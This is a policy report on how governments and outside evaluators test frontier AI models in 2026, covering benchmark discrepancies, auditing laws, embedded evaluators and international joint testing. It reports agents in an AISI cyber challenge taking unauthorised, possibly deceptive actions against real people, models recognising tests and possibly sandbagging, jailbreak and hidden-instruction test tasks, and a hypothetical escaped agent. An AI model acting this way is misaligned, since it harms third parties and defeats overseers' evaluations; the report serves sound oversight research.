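The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. CAISI's report of 8 July scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The joint report with AISI, published 15 days later, gave 24 per cent without explaining the change. The gap is small but larger than the 0.9-point margin CAISI had attached to its score. This fits a warning from earlier international exercises, which the AI Security Institute quoted in 2025, that "small methodological changes can have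 a large impact on testing outcomes".

### Secret tests and models that recognise a test

Institutes keep some tests secret, as Scale AI did with its chemistry questions, so that models cannot learn the answers in training. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 79 per cent. On PortBench, CAISI's secret software test, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and Opus scored 60 per cent. The gap could be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek had learned from the public questions. But the gap was also wide on a public hacking benchmark, at 32 per cent to 46 per cent, so prior exposure is probably not the whole explanation, and harder tests may separate the two models better.

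Secrecy makes results harder to compare. Another institute cannot run PortBench to check CAISI's figures, and if it builds its own secret test, nobody outside can tell whether a different score comes from the model or from the questions. Institutes can share a test privately, as AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3. Each extra copy makes a leak more likely, but governments that want to rely on each other's results probably have to accept some of that risk.

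Models can also detect that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment and trying to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of AISI's research history.

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently from one that thinks the work is real. It might follow rules more carefully, take risks because it assumes nothing is real, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (sandbagging). Two institutes' test environments contain different clues that the model is being tested, so the same model could recognise one test and not the other. The institutes would then report different behaviour even if they had used the same tasks, budget and model version. Reading the model's written reasoning helps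 only partly, because AISI found that models often broke a test's rules without mentioning it there.

### AISI's finding of August 2026

A test can also reveal something it wasn't designed to measure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

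According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, this episode was the clearest case AISI had seen of an agent using sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. A score that recorded only whether the agent solved the challenge would have missed it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic, and its researchers then reviewed all the runs. The episode supports the case for outside testers who can see complete transcripts, but it also shows a weakness at AISI, which had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

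AISI ran the test under unusual conditions. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which testers commonly do to measure a model's full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Some agents acted outside the permitted limits even with workable instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI could not establish when an agent understood that its actions were real.

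The counts do not support a comparison between the two models. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained such actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fisher's test assumes that the runs are independent, but some agents found and reused material that earlier agents had left online, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often these models would behave this way elsewhere.

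AISI responded by adding live monitoring and restricting internet access in its cyber ranges. The restrictions make the tests safer, but newly tested models cannot download tools as freely as earlier models could, so a lower score might reflect the tighter controls rather than weaker ability. To separate the two effects, AISI would have to retest some older models under the new rules.

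## Licensed auditors and evaluators placed inside companies

Governments can leave much of the checking to private firms and non-profit groups. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, and California will certify organisations that test models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These outsiders could see more of a company than AISI does in a short test before release. But the company usually chooses them, sometimes pays them, and can often remove evidence from what they publish.

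### State laws and the White House accord

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and safety rules for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

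Each large developer must publish a safety framework and update it annually. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Covering internal use is a strength, since most government testing comes too late to do so. The act also sets rules on access for the audit and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Its whistleblower protections, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, could help auditors learn about problems that managers leave out of the documents.

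An audit of this kind can show that a company broke the promises in its framework, but the company writes that framework itself, so a developer with modest promises could pass easily. The reports may also become outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart, so an annual audit could miss a whole generation of models.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The March 2026 version of AB 1405, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, banned conflicts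 of interest and had the same agency handle reports of misconduct. Legislators may have changed those details before the final vote. Neither bill appears to require developers to hire an auditor or verification organisation.

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because nobody has objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on. Bennett is right that the science is immature. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if it is unclear what those tests prove,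 and a registry can exclude dishonest auditors in the meantime.

The White House accord of 29 September is much looser. NPR reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Companies can therefore choose an evaluator, who need not check them against any stated standard. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* noted that nobody had settled how to fund these outsiders, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

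| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | Developer | Probably the developer, from bodies the state has approved | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer | Probably the developer | Left open |
| What may the auditor see? | Access under rules in the act | Not confirmed | Left open |
| What is published? | Audit results, under rules in the act | Not confirmed | Left open |
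| What follows a failed audit? | Possible penalties if the developer broke the act | Not confirmed | No legal sanction |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with continuing access to its models and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement on 12 September 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, as Martino Lena pointed out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

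Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would probably not meet. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

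Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could choose their methods, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. New firms are the least able to resist such a condition because they have no established relationship with the company.

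The companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. One safeguard discussed was a rule barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because there are so few experienced evaluators, the rule could leave some companies without a good one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate review, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It combined deep access with heavy redaction. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

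METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and speed up other developers. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about speeding up other developers is serious, since METR was worried about the pace of progress, but it also gives a company grounds to withhold the evidence that matters most. McCandlish said the review began before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it, so it does not count as fulfilling Amodei's promise.

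### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
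|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is only provisionally agreed |
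| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

The assessors can receive intermediate model versions, source code and training data, which gives them much more access than black-box testing. But OpenAI limits what each assessor can pursue. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to withhold data simply because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará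 investigadores externos* (2026).

The rules on Apollo's interviews are especially restrictive. Its evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

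If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning from the monitoring system, Apollo could search the monitoring records for evidence. If it found none and OpenAI would not confirm the story, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined an attestation. Employees might also hesitate to speak to Apollo. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

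Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. Judging by the published terms, he is right, because an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague.

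### Outside evaluation in the EU

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the code's risk assessment. It can also skip it if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

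Both exceptions depend partly on the developer's judgement. The second could become important because Illinois's audits, the American accord and the embedded programmes will all compete for the same small group of evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The AI Office can still use its powers to demand documents or test a model.

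Martino Lena objects that the code lets developers decide which of their choices to disclose. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was capable but unwilling. That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but an outside evaluator who accepts the company's scoring rule also accepts its judgement about whether it is worse to overstate or understate a model's ability. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of where such judgements arise, so that the office can compare developers.

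Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. If the teams answered to a public body, a developer could no longer choose a friendly evaluator or settle the terms in a private contract. It is unclear who would employ them, whether a company could refuse them or what they could publish. The American government might also object. In September the White House reportedly opposed giving British testers new models before its own review, and European officials working inside the same companies would see far more than the British testers would.

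### When the audited company pays

An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid findings that would anger its client. Illinois's annual audits create this incentive because developers hire their own auditors. The incentive is stronger when the auditor also sells the client other services, because an unwelcome report could cost the auditor much more than the audit fee. Since 2002, after the collapse of Enron, US law has restricted the other services that accountants can sell to listed companies they audit.

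Doing the work for free removes only part of the problem. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and computing credits from developers. Its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free, according to McNerney's office. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

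The investigators needed that help because they had too much material to read. Mother Jones reported that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Even an honest evaluator can depend on the company it is investigating if it lacks enough time and its own computing budget.

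OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These remedies are easy to adopt, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it. The evaluators' proposed ban on other business would go further. A system in which a public body chose the auditor and paid it from a fund financed by all developers would also go further, because the auditor could then criticise a company without losing its fee. The public body would need enough expertise to choose well, and the auditor would still need the company's cooperation to see anything confidential.

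Companies can also influence a report through its timing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it needs a fixed deadline. Otherwise, the developer could delay an embarrassing report until after a release.

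### What a foreign government could do with the report

Of these arrangements, the Illinois audits may be the easiest for a foreign government to use, because state law requires them every year and sets rules for publishing the results. The government could learn from them whether an American developer had followed its own safety framework, but it would still need other evidence about what the newest model can do and whether the framework is strict enough. The White House accord is much less useful, because it gives foreign governments no right to a report, and two companies could both claim to comply after very different checks.

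Embedded evaluators can produce better evidence, but a foreign government may see little of it. METR works with AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, so both bodies have some basis for judging METR's competence, though this does not entitle them to a developer's secrets. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A developer could agree to give governments a fuller, confidential version of the evaluator's report, which would be especially useful where the company and the evaluator disagree.

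METR and Anthropic had such a disagreement in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A foreign government can read both views, but to decide between them it would need the private version of the risk report and the internal data that Anthropic shared with METR.

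## Joint testing and the sharing of results between governments

Governments that cannot see a developer's confidential data can still test models together. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have published three joint exercises since November 2024. They learned much about how to compare tests, but they worked mostly on models anyone can download. They have published no arrangement for exchanging confidential findings about closed models.

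### What the Network does

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul. Its ten members are the bodies that handle AI testing for nine countries and the EU. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) calls them "technical organisations". The Network has no inspectors, and it cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or delay a release. Some members have such powers at home, as the EU's AI Office does under the AI Act. An international inspectorate has been proposed, but none exists.

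The United States was the Network's first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Britain is coordinating the Network in 2026 and leads the drafting of shared guidance. The Network's early priorities included model testing and the risks of AI-generated content. It took a new name in December 2025 and narrowed its focus to the science of evaluation, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explained.

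Members give different reasons for taking part. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre, then called CAISI, wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". UK AISI wants shared ways of understanding AI to "build trust and support confident adoption". The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives the aim as managing the risks of AI systems "before they cause harm".

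These aims do not conflict while members are working out how to score a test, but they could when members decide which models to test and what to publish. A report on the weaknesses of a Chinese model would suit the American aim very well, while a report on an unreleased American model might not.

### The pilot of November 2024

American, British and Singaporean teams spent October and November 2024 testing Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions; and MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. Models already scored close to the maximum on the first two. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explained that the teams accepted this because they wanted to practise testing together.

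On GSM8K, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent and the United States scored it at 96.4 per cent, although both had given it the same eight worked examples. The teams were able to trace the gap of 6.5 percentage points to technical settings because they exchanged code and logs as well as final scores. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, and Britain's score was 94.8 per cent.

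Scores on SQuAD2.0 ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States, whose team had put more work into its prompts. Neither score was a mistake, and the teams concluded that testers should report results for several prompting strategies. They also discussed registering their plans before a test begins.

The American team ran MMMLU and found that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Part of the gap may have come from the test, because the team had written the worked examples in English. Members decided that they needed native speakers.

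### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. A separate AI model, known as a judge, graded the answers, and human reviewers checked the grades.

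*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent, without saying which was which. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories.

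The judge was less reliable than it appears from these averages. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. In most of these disagreements, the model had begun with a warning and then given harmful information. For example, when asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, one model explained what the test needed and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

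Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so under Canadian law. Two governments could so run the same test, get the same answers and still disagree about how many were unsafe.

Britain led a separate cybersecurity test of Mistral Large, using a benchmark from France and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. Members agreed on their prompts beforehand and used the same software, which made the review faster than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). American staff contributed only to the analysis of this part. The Network warned against treating the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release. The results came from a single run in each language,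 and some languages had few reviewers.

### Agents in July 2025

The largest exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools and work through a task in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were the ten from February, with Hindi in place of Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, some had a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent had to read, and others were harmless but easy to handle carelessly. In one, the agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

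Model A, a large closed model, passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed about 23 per cent. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent. In the February exercise, which involved only conversation, the highest pass rate was about 99 per cent.

The low scores make the danger look somewhat greater than it is, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

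One AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on an average of about 23 per cent of tasks and another on about 28 per cent, and both were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so countries that use those languages have the most reason to keep human reviewers.

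In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 tasks. They gave each model ten attempts per task and then changed one setting at a time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Stronger models have since gained much more from higher limits, so this result is not a reliable guide to the models of 2026. Faults in the virtual machines affected 13 to 40 per cent of the failed tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

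That summary also names Model F as the one that did worse when testers increased the randomness of its answers, whereas Seah and colleagues name Model E. The mix-up does little harm because both models are anonymous, but it gives governments a reason to exchange full reports as well as summaries.

### The American absence and the choice of models

The United States did not take part in the July exercise. The published list of participants omits it, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which records every member's role in all three exercises, reaches the same conclusion. Neither source gives a reason. The testers did use an American version of Cybench, which CAISI had created and published on GitHub.

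Nothing published suggests that any exercise used an unreleased model. The first two exercises used named models that anyone could download. In the July exercise, Model A and one of the judges were closed and anonymous, so outsiders cannot completely rule out that one of them was unreleased. But an unreleased model was hardly necessary for a project about methods. The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 in a separate project.

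The exercises are therefore good evidence that institutes can compare their methods, but poor evidence that ten governments could test a new closed model together in the few weeks before its release, when developers limit access and the results may be secret.

### Who can repeat the tests

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Britain and Singapore helped lead all three exercises. Australia ran tests in the later two, and France, South Korea and the AI Office ran some in July 2025. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs.

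Kenya's case shows why this matters for sovereign evaluation. Its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, and its staff translated and reviewed material in Kiswahili. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own system and supplied the scoring method. The public record does not show that Kenya could repeat the test on a new model without Singapore's help.

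Lack of money is only part of the explanation, because Canada, a rich country, had a similar role. Adan and colleagues note that the records do not show whether either country chose its role, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully. They propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would mainly require computing power and staff for open-weight models, while the developers of closed models would each have to agree to give several more governments access.

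Singapore and South Korea have since tried a more equal arrangement. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., June 2026) describes their tests of three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as processing refunds and welcoming new employees. The two institutes designed the tasks together, but each built its own test environment to see whether the environment affected the findings. None of the agents handled every task both correctly and safely.

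They also corrected a weakness of the 2025 exercise by scoring safety and competence separately. If an agent never sent an email, the testers did not credit it with keeping secrets out of the email. Two institutes that build separate tests for the same tasks can check each other's work better than a country that only reviews another's results.

Adan and colleagues had found no fourth exercise by the whole Network as of October 2026.

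### The documents of 2026

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, and in February 2026 the Network published the principles they had agreed on. Under these principles, evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, check the quality of their results and report the uncertainty. They should also report each evaluation separately, explain the main findings in plain language and consider different languages and cultures.

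Members had not agreed on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. They also had not decided how flexible a standard report should be or what evaluators should share.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is the Network's first guide to best practice, written for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade. It is more specific than the February principles:

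- Evaluators should score all models by the same criteria. They may use different prompts for different models if they want to find the most each model can do.
- They should keep the questions used to improve the prompts separate from those used for the final result. As a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent go to the first group and 20 to 30 per cent to the second.
- They should check AI judges against human reviewers on a representative sample.
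- They should record the exact model version, the company serving it, the settings and whether safeguards were on, and keep the full logs.

The rule on prompts would have settled the argument over SQuAD2.0 in the pilot, because the American and British teams could both have kept their own prompts as long as they stated what they were trying to measure.

The guide excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Governments need these tests most when judging a frontier model. AISI's cyber ranges, for example, test agents. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

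The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Mutual recognition, under which one state accepts another's test in place of its own, would require a common threshold as well as a common method, and the Network has not published a threshold.

### What can pass between governments

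Governments can exchange methods and software easily. Confidential findings and closed models need the consent of a company, a government or both.

| What one government might share | Does it pass now? | Contract or law in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Yes, in published guidance | None for most methods |
| Testing software | Yes, if its owner publishes it | None for open-source software |
| Public results | Yes | None once published, though a government can stop publication |
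| Confidential results | Only case by case | Agreements with developers; the US Trade Secrets Act; Article 78 of the EU's AI Act |
| Classified results | Only through secure channels between governments | US classification rules, backed by the Espionage Act |
| A closed model | The developer gives access to each government separately | The developer's contracts and trade secrets; US export controls |

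The best example of shared software is Inspect, which UK AISI made open source in 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Inspect sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records the model's answers and actions in a common format. It comes with many public benchmarks, and testers can replace one part, such as the scoring, without rewriting the rest. Singapore's Moonshot does similar work. With either tool, someone still has to supply the model and decide what counts as harm. The pilot used both, and the later cybersecurity tests used Inspect, so reviewers in different countries could read the same kind of log.

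Members do not want to publish everything they know about testing. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for openness with "selective disclosure". Under this approach, an evaluator would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous chemical, biological or cyber material and details of successful jailbreaks. Institutes can still share such material privately, as they did for the Kimi K3 tests.

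Confidential results are harder to share because they may contain a company's secrets. If AISI found a flaw in an unreleased model and wanted to warn Japan, its agreement with the developer would determine what it could say. The relevant terms of those agreements do not appear to be public. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act also requires officials to protect confidential information, but it allows them to exchange it with foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. AISI is not a regulator, so it might not qualify to receive such information.

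A developer could remove much of this difficulty by agreeing in advance that an institute may share serious findings with named governments. The company would give up some control, but it would not have to give each of those governments access to the model. The Network could draft a standard clause for these agreements, which would probably help its smaller members more than another guide to benchmarks.

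Classified results can be shared with fewer governments. The agencies that review American models under Executive Order 14409 use secret benchmarks, so even a single score might reveal something about the threshold. The NSA already shares intelligence with its counterparts in Britain, Australia and Canada, but the other six members of the Network are not part of that arrangement. It is not publicly known whether the NSA shares any results about AI models.

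One government generally cannot hand a closed model to another, because the developer keeps the weights. Even a willing developer may be unable to give a foreign institute access, as the American export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed in June 2026.

### Britain's offer and the US–China channel

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* did not name the countries or explain what they would receive. AISI could easily train foreign staff, help them use Inspect or test an open-weight model for them. It could offer less help with closed models, because it depends on developers for access and may not be free to share its findings. A country that relied on AISI's verdict would also be depending on Britain instead of American companies.

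Burnham also wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

- People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

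AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The G20 includes China and India, which are outside the Network, but neither Singapore nor Kenya is a member in its own right. The Compact could therefore bring in China, which has the second-largest group of frontier developers, but leave Singapore, one of the Network's most experienced testers, without a full role. The guardrail on independent checks will probably be the hardest to agree on. The American government has so far preferred voluntary testing, and in September it reportedly tried to delay British access to new models.

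After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September that the United States and China would also set up a direct channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

An incident channel requires much less of each side than joint testing does. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident and help stop it. Neither government would have to show the other a model or a test result. But China would have to trust the American explanation, because it would have no independent evidence of how the agent behaved before escaping.

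## Why developers share, delay or withhold their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have repeatedly given AISI unreleased models though they had no legal duty to, so they presumably expect to benefit. Sharing also has drawbacks for them, and in 2026 their own government added a large one.

### What a developer gains

Outside testers can find flaws while the developer still has time to fix them. In 2025, researchers testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent found vulnerabilities that OpenAI's engineers at first considered "useless" to an attacker because of other defences. The researchers combined them with a known technique for hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent about half the time, according to CyberScoop. Between May and August that year, OpenAI also gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, along with test models without guardrails.

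The British government told Parliament that AISI's findings led to "tangible changes" to models before deployment, as Parallel Parliament records. The government has reason to praise its own institute, but Anthropic has given a similar account. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government researchers' findings influenced changes to the company's defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with "deep expertise in national security areas", which a private firm would find hard to hire.

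Outside testing also makes a developer's safety claims easier to believe. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* cites tests by AISI, the American centre and METR as evidence that the company keeps its promises. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements for such testing. Credibility matters more when a company wants to sell shares. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" before its planned stock market listing, and the company pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities.

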